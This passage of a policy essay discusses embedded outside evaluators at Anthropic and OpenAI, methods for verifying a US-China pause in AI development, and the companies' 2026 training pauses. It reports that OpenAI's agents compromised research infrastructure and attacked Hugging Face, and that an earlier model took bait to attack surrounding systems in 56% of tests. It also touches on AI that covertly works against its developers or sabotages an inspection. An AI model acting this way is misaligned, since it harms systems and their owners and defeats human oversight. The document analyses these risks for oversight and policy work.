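A company chooses what to tell outsiders in its written reports, but embedded evaluators are supposed to see the evidence behind them. Using such evaluators was the only one of the three steps in Amodei's September plan that Anthropic could take without its rivals or a government, and it committed to doing so immediately. Evaluators could also publish their key findings "without editorial control", as Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes him. The company would keep a limited right to remove confidential details. Altman promised "employee-like access" the same day, and OpenAI later said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

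The companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company staff watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic told Reuters that this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking to approve the full text of reports.

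The proposed ban on evaluators working at two labs would protect secrets but prevent the same people from auditing both. An evaluator who has had inside access to both companies is best placed to judge whether they have stopped under the same conditions, or whether their models are similar.

### What Anthropic agreed to

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

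Anthropic excludes architecture details from what it shares with the evaluators because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, where the case is strong enough. It encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR team works in isolation from the rest of METR, so even METR colleagues with other projects at Anthropic can't see its work.

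METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic has no veto. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories that it fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
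- In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
- In the highest tier, which so far includes only METR, evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights.

The middle tier would suit many of the judgements that a pause requires. An evaluator who only had to confirm that a model scored below a limit would need the model and the test, but not a desk at the company or a company laptop. Checking that nobody was running an undeclared experiment would require the highest tier.

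Six people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. They would have to read as many documents as an employee does while designing their own evaluations. Krell is an outside commentator, but METR's earlier experience at OpenAI supports his view.

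After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site investigating OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

### What OpenAI agreed to

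OpenAI signed up four assessors a month after Anthropic's announcement, on 16 November. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company set out protocols for a secure on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. It presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that it did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge. The four engagements are quite different from each other:

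| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI decides which staff they may talk to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One training run; a broader review of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
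| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; it can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's publication terms are stronger than the access terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

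This rule would matter a great deal during a pause. Suppose an employee told an evaluator that a team was still running a banned experiment. Either the company would have to confirm an accusation against itself, or the evaluator would have to find the experiment in the records. A published refusal to confirm would warn readers, but they would probably not know what the warning was about.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees help evaluators by pointing out what they have missed. If someone not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards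 exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

Mother Jones adds that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the research teams, and that it calls METR's scope "less expansive" than METR proposed. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Thezvi is glad the programme exists and finds the four assessors credible, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, because people with employee-like access could discover things outside their assigned scope. Thezvi also observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A pause needs evaluators to check that kind of compliance.

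Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to speak. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. But staff who are unsure which conversations could get them fired will probably tell an evaluator less, whatever the access agreement allows.

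### A finding that the public can't check

METR's November report on Anthropic shows how much outsiders can learn with deep access, and where redaction limits them. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's work. The review began before Amodei's pledge, and Anthropic regards it as separate from the embedded programme.

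METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At that range of speeds, a year's worth of the earlier progress now takes between four and about nine months. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

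Evidence of accelerating AI development might start a pause aimed at recursive self-improvement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Officials who relied on the public report alone would have thought such a threshold was further off than it was.

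Risk reports are the companies' own accounts of how dangerous their models are and how well their safeguards work. Outside review can improve them. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a section of Anthropic's February report, the second written to reflect changes Anthropic was expected to make to the public text. But reviews take time. METR's two reviews of sections of the August report are dated 20 October and 5 November in its list of publications. That delay would be acceptable when deciding whether to lift a pause, but it might be too long when deciding whether to start one.

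Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's acceleration report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. The redacted material included METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR said it saw no major bottleneck over the next 12 months but wasn't confident about this. Readers can't examine the analysis, so they have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

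Redactions aren't always this damaging. METR ran a pilot study in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk of rogue AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, none of the companies had withheld anything else important to its conclusions. Such a statement reveals no company secrets, and regulators could require one in every evaluator's report.

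### Secrets, security and rivals

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying.

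McCandlish's second argument is better than the first. A method that speeds up research is equally dangerous whether it spreads by theft or by publication, and a pause would achieve little if everyone outside it could learn how to catch up from the disclosures it required. But the argument applies much better to methods than to results. A company can reveal that its progress has doubled, or that a model has reached a certain perplexity, without explaining how. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in redacting broadly, since the same redactions protect its lead.

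*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues for publishing the evidence itself because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. Cotra therefore thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than anyone can currently do. If evaluators have to use their own judgement and can't show their reasoning, other researchers can't find their mistakes or turn good practice into a standard.

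Her objection is strongest for the decision to lift a pause. An evaluator's approval would be a weak reason to resume if nobody else could see the basis for it. A trusted evaluator's word might be enough on the narrower question of whether a company has stopped training, because that question has a fairly clear answer.

One compromise would be to publish redacted evidence after a fixed delay, such as a year. Commercial secrets lose value quickly in a field where rivals are months apart. Other researchers could then check whether the evaluator had judged well, which would give evaluators a reason to be careful. Delayed publication wouldn't help anyone decide whether to start a pause now, and it would be unsafe for methods that remained dangerous.

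Confidential disclosure also creates a security risk. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes no sensitive information was accessed in either case, but regards both as near-misses.

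Every extra organisation that holds a secret adds to the risk of a leak. If five organisations hold the same data and each has an independent 4% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. Evaluators who work on company hardware in the company's offices don't need to take copies away, which greatly reduces this risk, but the company then controls the equipment they use.

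### Reports written to satisfy the rule

A company can meet a duty to disclose and still tell people little. Thezvi values the risk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have published because they often reveal things that embarrass the companies, but he doubts that a law could specify such a report in a way that a reluctant company would find hard to game. A developer could truthfully describe its tests at length and leave out the one that mattered.

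Specific requirements leave less room for this. A company can answer "describe how you manage catastrophic risk" with generalities, but "state how much computation your largest training run has used so far" has one right answer. Most of the information needed to start a pause and keep it going is of the second kind. The safety evidence needed to lift a pause is not, so an outside reviewer adds most there. Amodei wants legislation to require testing and audits and embedded evaluators as well as risk assessments. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have complied with the law, which would give them a reason to look for dangers that their reports didn't have to mention.

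### Who chooses the evaluators

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot trouble early. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that regulators send examiners to a bank, whereas Anthropic chose METR, wrote the terms and could presumably end the arrangement. OpenAI likewise chose its four assessors.

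Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, objects to relying on evaluators and standards bodies that the industry has shaped. The evaluators' finances partly support her objection, though less for METR than for others. METR is funded by donors and takes no payment for its assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies have let it use their models for free. Goodfire has closer ties to the industry. Thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture.

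METR's conduct is some evidence against the objection. In the same month that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, METR published the finding that Anthropic's risk report understated the acceleration, which an evaluator anxious to please would have avoided. But evaluators may depend on developers more for access than for money. An evaluator that publishes too many unwelcome findings might lose access to information it can't get elsewhere.

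A government could remove much of this pressure by assigning evaluators to companies and paying the evaluators from a levy on the whole industry. Companies would then have to admit evaluators they hadn't chosen and accept terms set by someone else. The government would still have to recruit from the same small group of organisations, because few others have the skills. It would also need the power to decide what evaluators can access. If a company couldn't dismiss an evaluator but could keep them out of Slack, that evaluator would be only slightly better off than the ones OpenAI has now.

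## Checking compliance, and how long the checks stay reliable

A pause between the United States and China needs checks that work even if one side wants to cheat. Each government can order its own companies to admit evaluators, but the United States would not stop training models because a Chinese inspector said that Chinese labs had stopped, and China would be equally sceptical of an American inspector.

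Most proposals start with chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by scientific advisers, gives the main reason: frontier AI needs computing power, and governments can control where the hardware goes and how it is designed. Chips are also physical objects made in a handful of factories, whereas a new training method can be sent by email.

### From declaring chips to auditing training

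Each country first declares how many AI chips it has, where they are and who owns them. Inspectors can't detect a breach from the declaration alone, but if a chip later turns up somewhere else, that is evidence of a breach, and they don't have to prove what the chip was doing.

Inspectors next count the chips and compare the total with manufacturers' records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry that follows chips from the factory to each owner, with identity checks on buyers. This would reveal large diversions but be weakest for chips sold before the registry existed. Small errors also matter. If a country owns five million AI chips and inspectors can account for 98% of them, the missing 2% is 100,000 chips, about as many as OpenAI probably used to train GPT-6 Astra.

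Audits of data centres show whether the declared chips are there and what they are used for. Inspectors could read the operator's records or attach monitoring devices to the machines. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that it isn't enough to check totals, such as the computation that went into a model or the split between training and inference. A safety experiment and a capability experiment can use the same amount of computation. Audits also miss undeclared sites, and they take time. If inspectors visit 10 of 200 declared sites, chosen at random each month, they have about a 26% chance of reaching a particular site within six months.

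More intrusive audits catch more violations, but they also reveal more secrets to inspectors. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness that would reassure a rival can also make a country less secure.

The countries would then confine training to audited clusters. Training anywhere else would be a breach, whatever model it produced. Inspectors could also review the code of the permitted runs, which Scher (2026) considers especially valuable in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. A secret lab might invent a better training method on a few chips, but would want a large cluster to use it. If monitors covered all the large clusters, reviewers could notice an unpublished method. They would still miss a project that did both its research and its training in undeclared data centres.

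### Why research is harder to check

Aaron Scher is also the lead author of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which restricts research as well as training. His 2026 paper leaves open which research governments should ban and asks how they could detect it. He cites an estimate that researchers developed around half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the computing capacity of fewer than eight high-end chips. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

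The task is less hopeless because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which ideas work at scale. Few people can advance the frontier, too. Scher roughly estimates that there are tens of thousands, which is a manageable number for investigators.

Scher lists 28 ways to check or discourage banned research. For secret projects, he has the most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could pay for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does when it gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. They could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family. These methods can expose a project at an unknown location, but they depend on somebody talking or making a mistake.

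Inspectors would also need the right to investigate tips. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site in a member state at short notice, and that state has no right to refuse. No member has used this power, so even a strong legal right may do little if governments fear that using it would harm diplomatic relations.

Known AI companies are easier to watch. Auditors could work there full time, as federal inspectors have done at American nuclear power stations since 1978. Companies could register research plans in advance, and several employees from different divisions could certify that no banned work was under way. Scher prefers automated checks, such as an AI system that checks all the company's code and reports to inspectors only whether it found a violation. This would protect commercial secrets, but inspectors would have to know that the system had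 seen all the code, that nobody could trick it, and that it was not trying to sabotage the inspection.

Checks that rely on people will weaken as AI takes over more of the research. A secret project with human researchers has to recruit them, and each recruit is a possible whistleblower. If models could do the research alone, the project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. It would also need fewer chips each year. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* estimates that the price of AI inference falls 98% a year, compared with 30% for the chips' raw computing power. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

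A ban might work fairly well even where the checks are poor. Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because investors would leave and most people obey the law. He calls this figure speculative. The estimate is most plausible for companies and universities, and much less plausible for a government running its own secret programme.

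The checks could do harm too. Software that monitors researchers for banned work could also monitor them for unwelcome political views, and Scher warns that governments might use such tools for repression or to suppress legitimate research.

### Breakout time

No system of checks will catch every breach immediately, so it matters how much a cheater can achieve before anyone notices. For this reason, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the country's nuclear material and equipment so that it would still be at least a year away from a bomb if it broke the deal.

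A proposal written just before the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping applies the same approach to AI. It would set the limit far enough below the dangerous level that a skilled, well-funded team would need two or three years to get from one to the other. "Dangerous" here means AI that can fully improve itself or help somebody carry out a biological attack. The gap is deliberately generous because nobody can estimate this interval well, and governments would still have time to respond if three years turned out to be one.

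AI is harder to limit this way than uranium because each better model can speed up work on the next one. The proposal's author guesses that full self-improvement is one or two years away at the current pace, so today's best models would already be over the limit. Companies would have to destroy the weights of models such as GPT-6, or governments would have to cut the number of chips anyone could hold.

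Cutting the number of chips seems better than deleting models. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't prove that nobody kept a copy of a deleted model. Deletion also can't reduce available AI capabilities below those of the best models whose weights are already public, which the author puts six to eight months behind the frontier. And a company can get its chips back when the pause ends, but it would have to retrain a deleted model.

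### A ten-year margin that lasts less than three

Breakout time shrinks during a pause if chips and methods keep improving. Suppose that when a pause begins, a hidden cluster would need 10 years to pass the agreed limit, and that hardware and methods together improve threefold a year. If we recompute the breakout time after $t$ years, using the technology available then, it is

$$B(t) = \frac{10}{3^t} \text{ years}$$

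| Years since the pause began | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years |
| 1 | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 1.1 years |
| 2.7 | 6 months |
| 3 | 4.4 months |

If inspectors need six months to find a hidden cluster, the checks stop being reliable after about 2.7 years, because a cheater could then pass the limit before anyone noticed. That estimate is slightly optimistic, since the formula assumes the cluster's technology doesn't improve once the cheating starts. If the cluster could use every improvement as it arrived, the checks would stop being reliable after about 2.5 years.

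In general, if breakout time starts at $B_0$, detection takes $D$, and technology improves by a factor of $g$ each year, the checks last

$$t = \frac{\ln(B_0/D)}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

The formula shows why limits on chips and research are so valuable. Suppose the threefold improvement consists of hardware that gets 1.5 times better each year and methods that get twice as good:

| Change | Yearly improvement | How long the checks last |
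|---|---|---|
| No limits | 3 | 2.7 years |
| Detection takes three months instead of six | 3 | 3.4 years |
| Chip limits stop the hidden cluster's hardware improving | 2 | 4.3 years |
| Research limits slow methods from 2 to 1.2 | 1.8 | 5.1 years |
| Both limits | 1.2 | 16.4 years |

Doubling the speed of detection keeps the checks reliable for only about seven and a half months longer, whereas the two limits together keep them reliable for six times as long. But research limits are the hardest to verify.

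Governments would also have to lower any FLOP limit as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using a broad set of capability tests to decide when. If a model reached a given score with less computation than any model before it, a panel of experts would tighten the limit. This would catch disclosed improvements but not those a secret project kept to itself.

### A model of when an agreement stops working

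Even if a breach is detectable, both countries have to think checking is worthwhile. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models how long they might continue to think so.

Suppose one country leads another by six months. The follower improves through its own research and by learning the leader's methods. It learns less from the leader as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. If both agree to pause and the follower secretly carries on, the leader has 12 months to find out and restart before it loses its lead.

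In the model, computing power doubles every six months even while both countries comply, and this doubles the speed of research each year. A secret programme that starts later therefore takes less time to catch up, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time. If the rival does respond, they are back in a race. With a probability $p$ that the rival finds out in time, cheating is worth

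$$3.2(1-p) + 1.0p$$

Compliance is at least as good once $p$ reaches about 32%. If monitoring uncovers secret work at an average rate of $m$ findings a month, the chance of a finding within $w$ months is $1 - e^{-mw}$, so deterring a breakout requires

$$m \ge \frac{0.383}{w}$$

As catch-up time falls, the countries have to monitor more intensively. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by $27m$, and neither will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, its gain from mutual compliance compared with a race.

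| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, when catch-up time is down to 6.9 months. After that, the countries could still deter a breakout, but at least one would rather race than pay for it. Gan also tests how the date moves when the assumptions change:

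| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months after an alarm | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

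Shared safety research helps because it makes compliance more valuable without making cheating more attractive. Near-equal rivals are the hardest case. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Such rivals could at least begin an agreement if the cost were half the baseline.

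The dates are illustrative, since Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring and has no evidence for several of them. But in every variation where the countries have any time to respond at first, they have less by month 24. The conclusion that checks weaken while chips accumulate is therefore much more reliable than any specific date.

More troublingly, deterrence provides little security. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, at a cost of 5.2, far more than either country would pay. The agreement would not reassure someone who thinks a single breakout could kill everyone.

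On the other hand, a cheat may gain less than the model implies, because it assumes that being overtaken is a decisive loss. In Gan's scenario, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats still reaches the final level of capability first, because it develops AI much faster once it restarts. The follower gains only if it can exploit its temporary lead, perhaps through cyberattacks or military advantage.

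The threat to restart must also be believable. In Gan's underlying scenario, a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of danger, a leader that caught its rival cheating would be better off staying paused than joining the race, and the follower would know it. With these risks in the model, an agreement becomes workable only after about six months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous, and stops working after about ten months.

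### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* contains the most detailed plan for a pause of this kind. The group recommends the plan, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Development continues slowly until 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, then pauses for five years and restarts in 2040.

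During the pause, both countries declare their chips, let inspectors count them and confine training to audited clusters, as described above. Plan A would also make research open. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios' *First look* that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* compares the plan to an ordinary arms control deal, except that research on aligning and controlling AI continues.

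Five years is longer than the three-year pause in Gan's example, but the same equations can be applied to longer pauses. The follower's catch-up time then falls from about 3.5 months after three years to about 2 months after four. To keep the agreement worthwhile almost until the restart, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes.

That calculation assumes the cheat can use all the chips it would have used in an open race. If inspectors had counted and audited most of them, a secret project would have only the rest. If it had 2% of the follower's chips, the same share as the missing chips in the earlier example, the agreement would end in about month 53 of the model instead of month 19. By then the scheduled restart is only seven months away, so a breakout would barely have time to succeed. Plan A's five-year pause therefore looks feasible in this model if inspectors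 can account for about 98% of the chips.

Other features of Plan A make its agreement harder to sustain. Open research would help the follower keep up, and the two countries might be near-equals by 2035. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, was six months behind and could hide 2% of its chips, the agreement would hold for only about 25 months. Plan A's pause also starts later than Gan's, when AI matches top experts rather than when it can automate engineering. In the model, the same chips do research ten times as fast at that later stage, which would presumably shorten every catch-up time.

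The model leaves out one of Plan A's safeguards, mutually assured compute destruction. Under that safeguard, a party that cheated would risk losing its chips as well as facing a race, so less monitoring might be enough to deter cheating.

Critics in the discussion of *AI 2040* focus on open research. One worries that researchers will publish a method so efficient that anyone could build superintelligence on modest hardware, and counting large data centres would not prevent this. He would restrict advanced knowledge to people with security clearance, and station Chinese officials in American labs and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter replies that both governments would then know the method, and each could use it in secret. The plan's defenders add that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe.

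Both objections seem right. Publishing research makes it easier to notice when companies cheat, but it also gives the latest methods to everyone running a hidden cluster.

### Overhang

Honest countries also accumulate chips, methods and data during a pause, and this overhang can make the restart abrupt. In Gan's model, going from AI that can automate engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed. The chips that build up during a pause shorten this period:

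| Length of pause | Time from automated engineering to superhuman science after a full-speed restart |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| 1 year | 11.2 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months |
| 5 years | About 1 month |

The last figure extends the model well beyond what anyone can know about AI research, and it assumes that computing power doubles ten times while nobody is allowed to use it for research. But it shows why critics fear a pause that restrains training but not the supply of chips. Governments might gain five years to prepare, then have a month to deal with changes that would otherwise have taken a year and a half.

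Supporters of a pause have two main replies. One is to cap chips too. If research capacity stopped growing, the period after the pause would take 18 months, just as before. A cap would also slow the fall in breakout time. But it would be expensive, because people want the same chips for inference. Governments could allow inference-only chips instead, if they could be sure that owners couldn't use them for training.

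The other reply is to restart in stages. In Gan's model, companies normally spend half their computing power on capability research. After a two-year pause, they would have 16 times as much computing power, so limiting capability research to about 3% of it would let research resume at its old speed. This works only if governments still have the will and the means to enforce a limit after announcing that the pause is over.

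Overhang may also be smaller than in the model, because companies buy training chips expecting to train with them and would presumably buy fewer during a long pause. Gan treats the growth of computing power as fixed but acknowledges that a pause could change investment.

Methods are harder to cap, because people keep finding new ones. Plan A deliberately slows improvements in methods and lets computing power grow. One of its readers points out that this makes a leaked discovery more dangerous, since so many chips would be ready to use it. A variant called Plan A* heavily restricts the supply of chips and does less to stop better methods. Its proponent thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. Plan A* is easier to verify, because inspectors can see chips. But a hidden cluster would get better methods every year, so its breakout time would keep falling.

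### What inspectors could use now

Governments could start some of these checks within months, while others exist only as designs:

| Task | Usable now or soon | Still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | Whistleblower rewards, interviews, intelligence work | Reliable lie detection |
| Counting chips | Manufacturers' records, export controls, identity checks on buyers | A global registry, and chips that can prove where they are |
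| Auditing data centres | Resident inspectors, inspection of records | Devices that show what a chip is doing without revealing secrets |
| Limiting training | Registration of large runs, review of training code by people | Tamper-proof limits built into chips, and proof of which data trained a model |
| Watching research | Registered plans, signed statements from staff | Automated code review that a rival government would trust |

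Most methods in the middle column rely on people's honesty or on access that a government can refuse. The methods in the last column would give distrustful governments much stronger evidence, but Scher says checks on how chips are used need significant research first. Al Ramiah and colleagues also say several of their mechanisms aren't ready, especially those that require hardware changes.

A pause that began in 2027 would therefore rely mainly on counting, visits and informants. These methods might be good enough at the start, when a hidden cluster would need the longest time to catch up. Better tools would have to be ready before that time became too short, so it makes sense to develop them now, whether or not a pause happens.

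### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments are still far from negotiating anything like this. In September 2026, they agreed to set up the hotline for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The agreement commits both governments to talk and to warn each other, but it sets no limits on AI development.

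On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could be useful groundwork, since a pause that starts when a model fails a test needs both countries to accept the test.

Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes a Chinese scholar who wants Washington to take concrete steps to undo the damage. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter increases its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the rate at which it absorbs the leader's methods increases it to 14.9. Chip restrictions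 can therefore give the leader more time to respond to a breakout. But inspectors need a country's cooperation to count its chips, and every new restriction gives China another reason to hide some.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent announced the most specific result the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That promise would be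 even harder to verify than a pause, because it concerns how armies use software rather than how many chips they own.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so they may well spend more time on the dispute over chips than on any plan to count chips.

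## The company pauses of 2026

In 2026, while governments were still arranging talks, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their frontier work several times. No treaty or law required them to stop, and neither waited for a rival to join. Each company chose what would trigger a pause, set the condition for ending it, and judged when that condition was met.

### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

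OpenAI began stopping work on 20 July, when it discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI shut down the container service for training, which gives agents separate compartments to run code in. The company also stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. This would have disrupted reinforcement learning (RL) most, because in this part of later training models practise on tasks, many of which need code and tools.

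On 18 August, OpenAI explained the halt in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Smaller runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

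Another trigger was OpenAI's unreleased model, Astra. By 7 August, the company had early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Although Astra had played no part in the attack, OpenAI delayed its release and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

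OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited way for models to run code, then decided separately whether each research workload could resume. Each had to meet new rules on isolation, network access and monitoring, and safety and alignment work had priority. OpenAI set a looser condition for the largest run. It wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead, but named no test or score that would be enough.

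The largest run restarted on 28 August, after the new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also published results from an alignment test. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face and added bait to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, took the bait in 56% of tests when it ran without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

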